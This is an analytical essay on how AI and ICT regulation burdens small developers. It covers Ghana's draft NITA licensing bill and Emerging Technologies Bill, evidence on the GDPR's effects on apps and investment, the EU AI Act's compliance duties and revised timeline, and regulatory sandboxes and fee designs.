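Ghana created its National Information Technology Agency (NITA) in 2008 to coordinate government technology and set standards. NITA's *National Information Technology Authority Bill, 2025* would turn the agency into a regulator of the whole information and communications technology (ICT) industry.

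Section 35 would forbid anyone to do business in the industry without a licence, and it counts developing or providing an ICT product as doing business. Section 36 lists six classes of licence:

- commercial ICT infrastructure;
- cloud hosting;
- software provided as an online service;
- partnerships on government digital services;
- national digital platforms;
- data centres.

The authority could create more classes. It might have to, because a crop-advice app that farmers download and use offline doesn't clearly fit any of the six. The app's developer would need a licence but might have no class to apply for.

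The authority would have ten days to consider an application and 60 days to notify a successful applicant. As under Kenya's rules for digital lenders, a missed deadline would not count as approval. A rejected applicant would be entitled to reasons and could appeal to a new tribunal, which are much better protections than any in India's advisory.

A licensed start-up would still need the authority's written approval to sell the company, merge or alter its business. Many start-ups change their product after the first one fails, and this clause could make them wait each time. Any ICT professionals they hired would also have to be certified by the authority first.

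The penalties don't match the seriousness of the offences. The table converts the bill's penalty units at 12 cedis each.

| Breach | Fine in cedis | Prison |
|---|---|---|
| Doing ICT business without a licence (section 35) | 24,000 to 60,000 | 6 months to 2 years |
| Providing ICT services without a valid licence (section 90) | 12,000 to 24,000 | 6 months to 2 years |
| Ignoring a directive or failing to supply required information (section 94) | 240,000 to 600,000 | None |
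| Transferring a licence without approval (section 42) | 600,000 to 2.4 million | 5 to 10 years |

Sections 35 and 90 punish essentially the same offence with different fines. A licensed firm that neglected to send the authority information would owe at least four times the maximum fine for having no licence.

If a company broke the law, its directors, managers and officers would be guilty too unless they proved that they had tried to prevent the offence. Kenya's AI bill is less harsh because it would hold liable only directors and officers who knew about the offence. Launch Base Africa's *Ghana’s Draft ICT Law Could Make Foreign-Backed Startups Illegal* warns that every shareholder would be at risk. The clause seems to cover only shareholders who are responsible for running the company, so a passive investor is probably safe, but one who sits on the board is not.

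### A software team with one foreign investor

Section 37 would limit licences to adult citizens and to organisations "wholly owned by a citizen". Suppose two Ghanaian programmers make software that reminds district clinics which patients have missed an appointment, and an investor in Nairobi pays their salaries for a year in return for 10% of their company. That stake would prevent the company from applying for a licence.

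The founders would have few good options. They could buy back the investor's share, but they have already spent the money. They could ask a Ghanaian friend to hold the share on paper, but the bill makes fronting for a licence a crime, with the same penalties as section 35. They could apply as individuals, but the company owns the software, so the investor would have to agree to give it up.

The bill's regulatory sandbox might help by giving participants temporary relief from some rules, but the authority would decide which rules and for how long. If it did not relax the ownership test, or if the test applied again when the trial ended, the founders would still have to meet it.

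The founders would be ineligible even if a good trial showed that more patients returned for treatment with their software, while a wholly Ghanaian-owned competitor could apply without testing anything.

Non-profits and universities might also have trouble proving that they are wholly owned by a citizen, because they usually have no owners in the ordinary sense. The authority might decide that giving away a health tool isn't a business, but the draft also covers any "related activity".

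The ownership test could affect even small firms that pass it, because many depend on foreign suppliers. A foreign company that sells access to its language model in Ghana is arguably providing an ICT service, and it could never qualify for a licence. It is unclear whether the draft applies to suppliers with no office in the country. If it does, a Ghanaian team could lose access to the kind of model that Penda's clinics use in Nairobi.

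Permits issued under the old rules would remain valid for only six months after the licensing law took effect, with no exception for foreign-owned firms. Yet Ghana has been trying to attract foreign investors. According to EY, a new investment law has been in force since 15 July 2026. Launch Base Africa reports that it removes the minimum capital requirements of $500,000 for wholly foreign-owned companies and $200,000 for joint ventures. An investor could therefore enter under the investment law and later be unable to use the investment because of the licensing law.

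### Fees that firms already face

Ghana's technology companies already face registration fees, which are separate from the draft bill. NITA's *IT Service Provider Registration* lists an application fee of 12,000 cedis (a little over $1,000 at late-2025 exchange rates) for a provider of business software. There is also an annual renewal fee. By comparison, a digital lender in Kenya pays about $190 in its first year. Because NITA's fee is fixed, it is hardest on firms with few customers.

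According to MyJoyOnline, NITA bases the fees on regulations from 2023 and 2025 that went through Parliament. The communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, has also defended the fees (GhanaWeb, *Sam George supports NITA's registration fees reforms*, 2026). A critic writing for MyJoyOnline replies that a price list can't give an agency the power to license anyone. This seems a good objection to requiring a licence, but a weaker one to charging for a service that another law already authorises.

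According to NITA's *Regulatory Services*, the agency aims to build a database of IT firms and professionals and to assess what local companies can do. The database could be useful, but it is hard to see why a start-up should pay 12,000 cedis to join it. Unlike the draft bill, the existing registration scheme does not exclude firms with foreign owners.

Because these fees are in force, researchers could measure their effect. It isn't clear how many firms have registered, or whether any have closed or moved abroad to avoid paying. NITA could help by publishing how many firms of each size register, renew or let their registration lapse each year.

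The available evidence on investment doesn't help much. Akpadie, Egbe and Nyarko (2026), in *Ghana's Digital Crossroads*, report that start-up funding fell from more than $120 million in 2024 to between $56 million and $90 million in 2025. But the ministry opened its consultation on the draft bill only in late October 2025, so the bill can't explain most of that fall. The registration fees might have contributed, but so might many other things.

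Launch Base Africa reports, without naming any of them, that some foreign founders are looking for Ghanaian partners to hold licences for them, while others are waiting to see what happens. This is some evidence that the draft has made investors nervous, but we can infer little from it about how many products Ghanaians will lose.

### A draft that keeps changing

The government first gave the public 12 days to comment, from 20 to 31 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ghana*. The bill attracted much more attention in May 2026, when developers and founders protested online. George responded that the circulating text was a "zero draft" with no legal force. Class FM's *Sam George says circulating NITA Bill draft has no legal force* (2026) reports that the ministry had not approved even the fifth version, and that the bill had not gone to Cabinet.

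According to Tech Labari's *Online Controversy Over A Regulatory Bill Leads To Tech Community Engagement*, George also described a much narrower bill that would apply mainly to ICT professionals in government agencies and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as data centres and banking systems. It would leave freelancers, start-up founders and developers of consumer apps largely unaffected.

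The newer version also drops a proposed levy of 1% on ICT firms' gross revenue. The levy would have been a heavy charge on young companies. A firm with a 5% profit margin would have lost a fifth of its profit, and a firm making a loss would still have had to pay.

These changes would remove most of the burden on small developers if they are kept in the final text. But Tech Labari's account doesn't mention the ownership test, and government websites still carried the old draft. Developers therefore had the minister's assurances but no new clauses to check them against, much like Indian start-ups in March 2024.

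Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations (2026) reports that George and the heads of several agencies reviewed its draft digital bills in June with help from the think tank IMANI. NITA got a new head in July, as the government moved to separate the agency's regulatory work from its commercial work (News Ghana's *New NITA Boss Takes Over Amid Reform Push*). The separation seems sensible, because an agency that sells technology services shouldn't also decide who may compete with it. The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament since then.

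The government has some good reasons for reform. Akpadie and colleagues say it aims to bring order to the industry, hold companies accountable and protect consumers. George also wants to stop public bodies from wasting money on overlapping systems, according to Rainbow Radio's *Sam George Defends New NITA Bill to Licence Ghana’s ICT Companies* (2026).

Most of this doesn't require a licence for every software firm. The draft already requires public bodies to get technical clearance for major purchases, which deals directly with waste. A free public register with a named contact for each company would help customers complain when something goes wrong.

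### Ghana's other bill, on AI itself

Akpadie and colleagues criticise the licensing bill for making no specific provision for AI. They are right that the bill contains no particular duties for AI systems. However, it would let the authority regulate emerging technologies and require the authority to review its rules as AI develops.

The ministry's *Emerging Technologies Bill, 2025* deals with AI directly and takes a much lighter approach. It would create a new agency to promote AI and other technologies, and leave enforcement to existing regulators for now. Developers would not need a licence or prior approval, but they would have to assess and reduce risks and follow general principles on matters such as bias, security, testing and consumer warnings. Kenya's bill has a somewhat similar risk requirement, but it sets the form of the assessment and Ghana's does not.

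A breach of any principle would carry an administrative penalty of 12,000 to 60,000 cedis, with no prison term. Anyone affected could also go to court, a right that Latif found missing from Kenya's bill. This would give a patient harmed by a carelessly built tool a practical remedy without making every developer wait for official approval.

But some of the principles are so broad that a careful developer could break them. Under one, AI systems "shall not spread false information". Since every language model makes mistakes, a health chatbot could breach this principle with a single wrong answer, even if the chatbot was more accurate than the advice patients would otherwise get. A duty to test for errors and correct them promptly would be fairer.

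The bill also requires human involvement in decisions that substantially affect people's rights, including those about health. A clinical assistant like AI Consult would meet this requirement easily, because a clinician makes every decision. Software that screens X-rays for tuberculosis might not, if it alone decides who gets a sputum test. Requiring a person to check every image would remove much of the software's benefit in a clinic with no radiologist. Regulators could avoid this by accepting regular checks on a sample of images.

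A simpler mistake is that nearly all the section numbers in the enforcement clause are one too low. The clause puts the Electoral Commission in charge of section 20, which covers the agency's annual reports, instead of section 21, which protects elections. The ministry could easily correct this, but until it does, developers can't be certain which regulator they would answer to. It is also unclear how far the bill has progressed. When the ministry reported on its review in June 2026, it did not name the drafts it was considering.

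### Precaution and protection

Ghana's licensing draft combines rules with different purposes. The ownership test is industrial policy, meant to build up local companies. Its burdens don't result from precaution, because the test places no duty on the product and applies whether or not the product might cause harm.

| Provision in the draft | Main purpose | Could it make a product safer? |
|---|---|---|
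| Licence for any ICT business | Order and accountability | Possibly, depending on conditions not yet written |
| Wholly Ghanaian ownership | Local control of the industry | Not for most software |
| Certification of ICT professionals | Quality of work | Possibly, if the certificate tests relevant skills |
| 1% charge on revenue, since dropped | Money for the regulator | Only indirectly, by paying for inspections |
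| Clearance of major public projects | Less waste and better standards | Yes, if officials test the system |

This distinction matters when researchers count the firms that a law has kept out. Suppose 100 small developers want a licence and 30 have a foreign shareholder. The ownership test excludes those 30, and five of the other 70 give up because of the fee and paperwork, so the law keeps out 35 in total. To measure the effect of licensing alone, researchers would need to estimate how many of the 100 would give up if there were no ownership test. If the rate were the same as among the 70 Ghanaian-owned firms, about seven would give up, and the ownership test would account for the other 28.

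Ownership can affect safety in a few cases. A foreign government might pressure the owner of a data centre that holds Ghanaians' identity records, and the United States reviews foreign ownership of telecommunications infrastructure for similar reasons. Such risks could justify an ownership test for a small number of critical systems, but not for software that reminds clinics about missed appointments.

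Protecting local firms may also have benefits, such as keeping profits and skills in the country. But Ghana's draft would exclude not only foreign companies but also Ghanaian founders who had raised any money abroad. Nigeria's ban on telephone companies in mobile money was similarly broad.

India's advisory was closer to precaution, since it dealt with unreliable products and possible harm to an election. It might also have helped domestic companies, because the minister's exemption for start-ups would have left the burden mainly on large platforms, many of them foreign. The Internet Governance Project describes the government's wider stance as protectionist. But large Indian platforms would have needed permission too, and Indian start-ups with foreign investors would still have been exempt.

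## European data and AI rules and small developers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure its effects on small firms. It probably discouraged some new apps and early investment, although the largest estimates are hard to trust. The EU's AI Act has become a model for laws elsewhere, but its main duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody has measured their effect.

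### How the GDPR could deter a developer

Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis, such as consent, to handle Europeans' personal data. It must also let people see, correct and delete the data it holds about them. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever is greater, so every company with revenue under €500 million faces the same €20 million ceiling, including the smallest.

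The GDPR deters developers through compliance costs, uncertainty and lower income from targeted advertising. It doesn't make them wait for permission to launch, so we can't use its history to estimate the harm from a long wait for a regulator.

### A million missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at about 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by nearly a third by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

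Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected country to compare with Europe. Within a year, 42% of apps made in the EU disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside it, including India. They concluded that the law had effects far beyond Europe, but the similar rates could also mean that something other than the law caused the apps to disappear.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused the drop in the number of apps on its Play Store. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to work with newer versions of Android, and it then removed many that didn't. It was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than 600,000 apps disappeared from the Play Store by the end of April 2018, before the GDPR applied. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the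 following quarters.

Janßen and colleagues argued that Google's clean-ups came too early or too late to explain the losses. They also found that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to disappear within a quarter, and that developers had rarely updated the apps that disappeared. But Google was trying to remove these same apps, so the patterns fit both explanations. Google's clean-up probably accounts for a large part of the losses.

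The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because deleting old apps doesn't stop anyone from launching a new one, and launches fell by about half in Apple's store too. The fall began before May 2018, which is consistent with either developers preparing for the law or a cooling app market.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, and some developers may have dropped an idea before building anything. Even so, one in eleven is far less than a halving of launches. No similar count seems to exist for AI rules in poorer countries.

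### Were the lost apps worth having?

Most of the apps that disappeared were little used. They made up about a third of the store's apps but only 3.3% of its usage, estimated from the number of new user ratings.

The apps that never appeared may have been a bigger loss. Before the GDPR, roughly a fifth of new apps reached 10,000 installations within a year or so, and 5% reached 100,000. Afterwards, the number reaching 10,000 fell by 44% and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of launches.

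| | Before the GDPR | After the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| New apps | 1,000 | 528 |
| Of these, apps reaching 10,000 installations | 200 | 113 |
| Of these, apps reaching 100,000 installations | 50 | 30 |

Developers seem to have given up nearly as large a share of the future successes as of the failures, which suggests they could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. If nobody can tell at the start which health tools will help patients, a rule that halved the number of attempts could also prevent nearly half of the good tools.

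However, the GDPR didn't test apps for quality. A safety check that found the weakest tuberculosis software, for example, would remove more bad products than good ones. Popularity is also a poor measure of benefit, since a game can have far more users than an app for midwives.

Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third. The estimate assumes that the law caused the whole fall in launches, and it leaves out any benefit from better privacy. The share of new apps asking for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, but part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

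### Investors held back

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied investment in young technology companies, using two databases of deals from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States, and by 30% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals.

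This study has a better comparison than the app study, but investors can move money between Europe and the United States, which would exaggerate the measured fall in European deals. If each region has 100 deals a month and ten move from Europe to the United States, Europe loses 10% of its deals, but the fall relative to the United States is 18% (90 deals against 110). Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes this less of a worry. The effect was strongest in the first six months, so some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law.

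Foreign investors seem to have been especially cautious. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, in both Europe and the United States. In data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19% in relative terms. A distant investor may find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with local law. This would matter a good deal in countries such as Ghana and Kenya if their start-ups have few local investors.

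### Smaller effects on established firms

Studies of established firms have found smaller effects. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied companies that sell to European consumers, and their estimates changed a lot between versions. An earlier version, *The GDPR effect*, put the average fall in profits at 8%. Tech Monitor reported a fall of about 12% for small IT firms and 4.6% for large ones.

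In the published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) estimated that technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1%. Sales didn't change, and the effect faded after about a year. They still found that smaller companies bore most of the burden. The study covers only patent-holding firms outside the EU, and its database has too few small and young firms. Frey and Presidente don't claim that the GDPR necessarily caused the fall in profits.

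Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, found no significant change in German firms' total innovation, but firms affected by the law shifted towards improving existing products. Their share of sales from improved products rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radically new ones fell by 0.9 points. This result came mainly from small and young firms. The researchers relied on managers' reports of whether data protection rules had affected their firms' innovation, and managers may blame a rule for a project that would have failed anyway.

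These results are compatible with the studies of apps and investment, because a cost that is modest and temporary for a firm with steady sales could still stop someone with no sales from starting. Company accounts show losses at existing firms but not the loss of businesses that never started.

### What the AI Act asks of a provider

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which according to the law firm Cooley include those used in hiring, education, credit, insurance, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Mistakes in these areas can do serious harm. In the Netherlands, an automated system contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against about 26,000 parents, and the government resigned.

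A provider of a high-risk system has to do roughly the following:

1. **Classify the system.** A provider can claim an exemption, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task, but must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.
2. **Manage risks and quality.** The business federation FEDIL lists a risk management system first among the duties. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning set procedures for building and checking its products.
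3. **Check the data for bias.** The provider must look for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and correct them.
4. **Secure the system.** It has to meet cybersecurity requirements.
5. **Write technical documentation.** The provider must finish this before launch and keep it up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 11*.
6. **Complete a conformity assessment.** This establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some products, an outside body has to carry it out.
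7. **Keep watching after launch.** The provider monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents.

This is a pre-deployment assessment when the provider assesses its own system, but much closer to prior approval when an outside body has to approve it.

The Act has no general exemption for smaller firms, but it lets them use a simpler documentation form and sets lower limits on their fines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest firms.

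The amendments extend much of this relief to larger companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either €150 million in yearly turnover or €129 million in assets. Companies within these limits can now use the same simplified documents as a team of three. This reduces any advantage the relief gave small teams over bigger competitors, though it doesn't raise their costs.

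### What compliance might cost

Estimates of the Act's cost are disputed, partly because they depend on how many systems will count as high-risk and how much of the compliance work careful firms would do anyway. The technical standards meant to specify how providers can comply were also late.

The EU acknowledges in the 2026 regulation that the burden is "heavier than expected". It blames late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The European Commission had warned that these delays could significantly raise costs for businesses and public bodies.

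The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most dangerous uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on content from generators already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
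| New bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. More than 40 civil society groups criticised the package of changes because they feared it would weaken people's rights.

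The delay helps small developers, but the transition rules favour products that are already on sale. Orrick explains that a stand-alone high-risk system launched before December 2027 needs to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A newcomer who launches an equally good product after the cutoff has to meet every requirement. The rule could also discourage a provider from replacing an outdated model with a safer one, because a substantial modification would trigger all the requirements at once.

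### A trade group's survey of delays

Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* says that regulation had delayed products at nearly 60% of small European tech companies, compared with 44% in the United States. The figures come from The App Association, a trade group that opposes much of Europe's approach to digital regulation.

*EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) describes the European survey, in which the polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned 557 owners and senior managers online in August and September 2025. Their firms had up to 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue. Of the 557, 123 were in Britain, which is outside the EU.

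About half of the firms developed AI, and the 60% figure applies only to them. Of these developers, 14% said regulations had "significantly" delayed their products, 45% said "somewhat" and 38% reported no delay. "Somewhat" could mean a week or half a year. The results refer to regulations in general, so respondents could have been thinking of the GDPR or competition law. The AI Act's high-risk duties didn't apply at the time, so the survey can't have measured the cost of complying with them, although some firms may have been preparing for them.

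The United States has no comparable federal AI law, yet 44% of developers there blamed regulation for delays. The gap of about 14 percentage points is therefore a better guide to any extra effect of European rules than the full 58% or 59%, though it could also reflect other differences between the two groups.

Of the same European firms, 61% thought regulation would speed up the use of AI by creating clarity and trust, while 16% thought it would slow it down. In its summary, the App Association omits this result and calls regulation "a brake".

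The App Association also estimates that delays cost the average small firm in Europe between $109,000 and $375,000 a year, but there seems to be a serious mistake in the calculation. Most of the total is money that firms could have saved with AI tools they had to wait for. For a delay of a year, the calculation is:

$1.75 million × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = about $313,000

The first number is a typical firm's yearly operating costs. The others are the share of firms that save money with AI, the share facing delays, the share of savings that depends on the delayed tools, and the share that firms can't recover in other ways. The calculation leaves out how much AI saves, so in effect it assumes that AI would eliminate all of a firm's operating costs.

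TechnoMetrica found a median saving of 8.9% among firms that saved anything. Including that figure cuts the loss from $313,000 to about $28,000 and the total to between $38,000 and $90,000, most of it from lost clients. The estimate for lost clients is also uncertain, because The App Association assumed that firms that lost clients also lost 5% to 10% of their revenue.

The firms' own forecasts of compliance costs are more useful. The largest group, 43%, expected to spend $5,000 to $25,000 or 50 to 200 staff hours a year. Another 26% expected to spend $25,000 to $100,000 or 200 to 500 hours. The hypothetical $20,000 used in earlier examples would be less than 1% of annual revenue for the typical firm in The App Association's calculation, which earns $2.15 million, but 40% for a team in Nairobi earning $50,000.

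### Selling to Europe from Nairobi or Dhaka

European law can apply directly to developers in poorer countries. The GDPR covers companies that target people in the EU, wherever they are based. According to Cooley, the AI Act covers providers that put a system on the EU market or whose systems' outputs are used there.

Suppose a company in Dhaka sells software that ranks job applicants to an employer in Germany. Hiring is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the company would have to complete the steps listed above before launching a new product. This would apply even if the software ran in Bangladesh, because the employer would use the results in Germany. A team that makes a maize app only for Kenyan farmers would have no duties under either law.

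Most technology firms outside Europe probably have little direct exposure to European rules. Frey and Presidente calculate that technology industries outside Europe sell, on average, less than 1% of their output to European consumers. That figure excludes sales to businesses, which are likely to matter more to a software company in Dhaka.

European rules could still harm patients and farmers in developers' home countries. If a Nairobi team uses income from European clients to fund a free clinic tool, losing those clients could end the tool. Some health developers, such as makers of tuberculosis software, also need European approval to sell to donor-funded programmes in Africa.

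### Copying the European model

EU rules could affect many more developers through imitation by other countries than through direct sales into the EU. By mid-2026, six economies outside the EU had passed laws covering AI in every sector, although not all of these laws closely followed the EU's.

| Place | Status | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Passed in May 2025 | No penalties; relies on publicity and existing laws |
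| South Korea | Passed in 2025 | Duties for high-risk sectors such as health, but no banned uses |
| Kazakhstan | Passed in 2025 | Risk classes like Europe's, with extra duties for highly autonomous systems |
| Vietnam | Passed in 2025 | Risk classes with different duties |
| Taiwan | Passed in 2025 | Law covering every sector |
| Uzbekistan | Passed in 2026 | Law covering every sector |
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria | Under debate in mid-2026 | Proposed laws covering every sector |

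None of the six is in Africa or South Asia. Very little information is available on how governments are enforcing these laws, and nobody appears to have published figures on how small firms have fared under them. A law's duties also don't always apply as soon as it passes, as Europe's timetable shows.

A country that copies the Act may not be able to copy the institutions behind it. Deasey-Weinstein points out in *When the framework doesn't fit* that the EU set aside roughly €1 billion to implement the Act and still fell behind. Only eight of its 27 members had named a single point of contact. Deasey-Weinstein works on AI policy for the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator. The islands are rich, so their main problem is a shortage of staff. A low-income country would usually be short of money too.

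These shortages would hurt developers most if the country also copied the Act's requirement for outside assessments. If the country had no assessors of its own, a developer would have to pay a foreign one or cancel the launch.

Governments may also copy an out-of-date version of Europe's rules. A bill based on the 2024 text would leave out the simpler quality management that Europe now offers to all small firms, and might impose high-risk duties sooner than Europe does. Some drafts also go further than the European rules. Kenya's bill would count agriculture as high-risk, although crop advice isn't among the high-risk uses Cooley lists.

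Researchers in Brazil and Nigeria can still collect the evidence that other countries lack. Janßen and colleagues could measure the fall in new apps only because they had started recording launches almost two years before the GDPR applied. Researchers in Lagos could begin a similar count of health and farming tools now, and another in a country with no AI bill, then compare the two if Nigeria's law took effect.

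## Rule designs that lighten the load on small developers

A regulator can often keep a safety requirement and still make it much cheaper to meet. Regulatory sandboxes are the best-known way to do this, and they probably help the firms that get in, but very few firms in poorer countries do. Advice from the regulator reaches far more firms for less money. Fee tiers and voluntary standards also seem sensible, though there is little measured evidence for either. None of these designs works well if the regulator has too few staff.

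### What the UK sandbox did for its firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. The sandbox admits financial technology firms in groups for six months of supervised testing on a limited number of customers. A case officer helps each firm plan its test and prepare its paperwork. In the first five rounds, the authority accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied.

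*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered a sandbox with firms that would enter later. In the two years after entry, firms raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. About 75% of sandbox firms were still operating when the researchers checked, compared with 60% of similar firms outside.

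Small and young firms gained most, and the extra money came especially from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the case officer's advice partly replaced legal expertise a small firm would otherwise have to buy.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found that participants did better than similar firms outside the sandbox. But participants did no better after the sandbox than before it, so the authority may simply have picked good firms. However, the fundraising comparison covered only 38 participants and 38 other firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

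Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that firms did not enter the sandbox at random. A firm might delay raising money until the regulator accepted it, which would make the sandbox look more useful than it was. The sandbox probably helped some small firms reassure investors, but the 15% figure is uncertain.

Firms that never entered the sandbox may have benefited too. After a start-up joined, more start-ups launched in the same industry and existing ones raised more money, according to Hellmann and colleagues. They suggest that newcomers can copy a solution the regulator has already accepted. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect to do the same. The pattern might also arise because firms apply from industries that are already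 growing quickly. Still, publishing the solutions it has accepted would cost a regulator very little.

### Few firms get in

By 2020, 57 countries had created 73 sandboxes for financial technology, 70% of them in emerging and developing economies, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). In one survey it cites, sandboxes had helped 180 firms, while innovation offices, which answer firms' questions about the rules, had helped 2,163.

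CGAP, which works on financial services for poor people, describes a similar gap in *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* It found that sandboxes received an average of 13 applications, while innovation hubs accepted an average of 170. Fewer than a quarter of sandbox tests were aimed at the needs of poor or excluded customers.

Entry requirements can be demanding for a small firm, as they were for the payments company Riha. Riha could not launch directly in Rwanda because its product used AI. It first approached the utilities regulator, which already had a sandbox, and then the central bank, which set up its own. The central bank required Riha to register as a separate company, appoint an auditor, and hire a finance director and a chief executive other than the founder. After almost two years, Riha was still the only firm in that sandbox and did not have full authorisation.

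Riha's managing director still praised the central bank, and the company said it could not have operated without the sandbox. But a three-person team making a clinic tool could hardly afford two extra executives, so a sandbox that requires them before testing begins keeps one of the main costs it was supposed to reduce.

Sandboxes are also expensive for regulators. In CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*, regulators reported using between one and 25 full-time staff and spending from $25,000 to more than $1 million, with some of these figures excluding salaries. Even at $25,000, a sandbox with one participant costs the regulator more than the hypothetical $20,000 compliance cost in the earlier examples, so it might be cheaper to pay the firm's legal fees directly.

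A developer of health or farming software in Africa would usually have no suitable sandbox to apply to. *Africa Sandboxes Outlook* (Amutorine, Rozo-Paz and Oyango, 2025) counted 25 national sandboxes in 15 African countries by October 2024. Nearly all were for finance, and only one, which had opened recently, covered AI.

The better argument for an AI sandbox may be that officials learn from it. Guio Español and König (2025), in *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world*, studied AI sandboxes in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, and emphasised learning about the technology and about gaps in the law. Kenya's Capital Markets Authority drew on sandbox tests of an online lending platform to write guidelines for crowdfunding. But such results may be uncommon. Half the regulators in CGAP's survey said they had changed rules after sandbox tests or similar schemes,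 but CGAP found little evidence of formal changes.

### Advice, exemptions and tailored permission

Many firms that apply to a sandbox don't need one. Singapore's financial regulator advised about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and three quarters of the applications it received ended with the firm withdrawing or going ahead without a test. Some that withdrew may have given up, but others probably just needed a clear answer about which rules applied. The World Bank describes guidance units as cheaper and easier to set up than sandboxes, and they don't give a few chosen firms an advantage.

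Australia has tried a simpler approach for small launches. A financial technology firm can test certain products without a licence for up to 12 months, starting as soon as it notifies the regulator. It must stay below 100 retail customers and keep its total exposure within A$5 million. Nobody has to review an application, so firms don't have to wait when the regulator is short of staff.

This could work well for some AI tools. In the earlier example of a health app, one version in twenty would do an average of $100 of harm per user. The expected harm is $500 with 100 users, compared with $100,000 with the full 20,000. A $20,000 check before the first 100 people try the app would therefore cost far more than the expected harm it could prevent among them.

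A small trial limits harm but doesn't prove that a product is safe. If a product sent home one patient in a hundred with an untreated disease, the chance that none of the first 100 patients was harmed would be about 37%. With 300 patients, it would fall to about 5%. A regulator could therefore raise the limit on patient numbers in steps, asking for follow-up results each time.

Regulators can also permit a particular operation by letter, as Kenya's central bank did for M-Pesa. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did something similar for Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning and information such as education and employment history. The bureau had a traditional model and Upstart's model assess the same loan applications. It then issued a no-action letter, which gave the company some assurance about how the bureau would apply fair-lending law.

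Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers at interest rates 16% lower, and the World Bank reports that the tests eased the regulator's concern about bias. Those averages don't show whether every group of borrowers was treated fairly, so the comparison between groups matters more. Such tests directly address the concerns of supporters of Kenya's AI bill, but they require skilled staff, and a letter to one company is of limited help to the next applicant.

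### Thresholds and fee tiers

A fee that rises with a company's size most directly addresses fixed compliance costs. Ghana's current fees depend on the type of business instead. Divine (2026), in *Regulating tomorrow's Ghana today*, reports fees of 20,000 cedis for financial technology firms and 10,000 for online sellers, and objects that a one-person app developer shouldn't be treated the same as a large infrastructure company. According to the registration website, an application can also take up to six months, and lower fees would not shorten that wait.

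Divine wants Ghana to define start-ups in law and reduce their fees for three to five years. Divine cites a Kenyan start-up act of 2022 as a model, but press accounts differ on whether Kenya ever enacted one, so it can't be counted as evidence that such acts work. The article's other details also need checking, because Divine mistakes penalty units for cedis, which makes some of the fines in Ghana's draft licensing bill look far too low.

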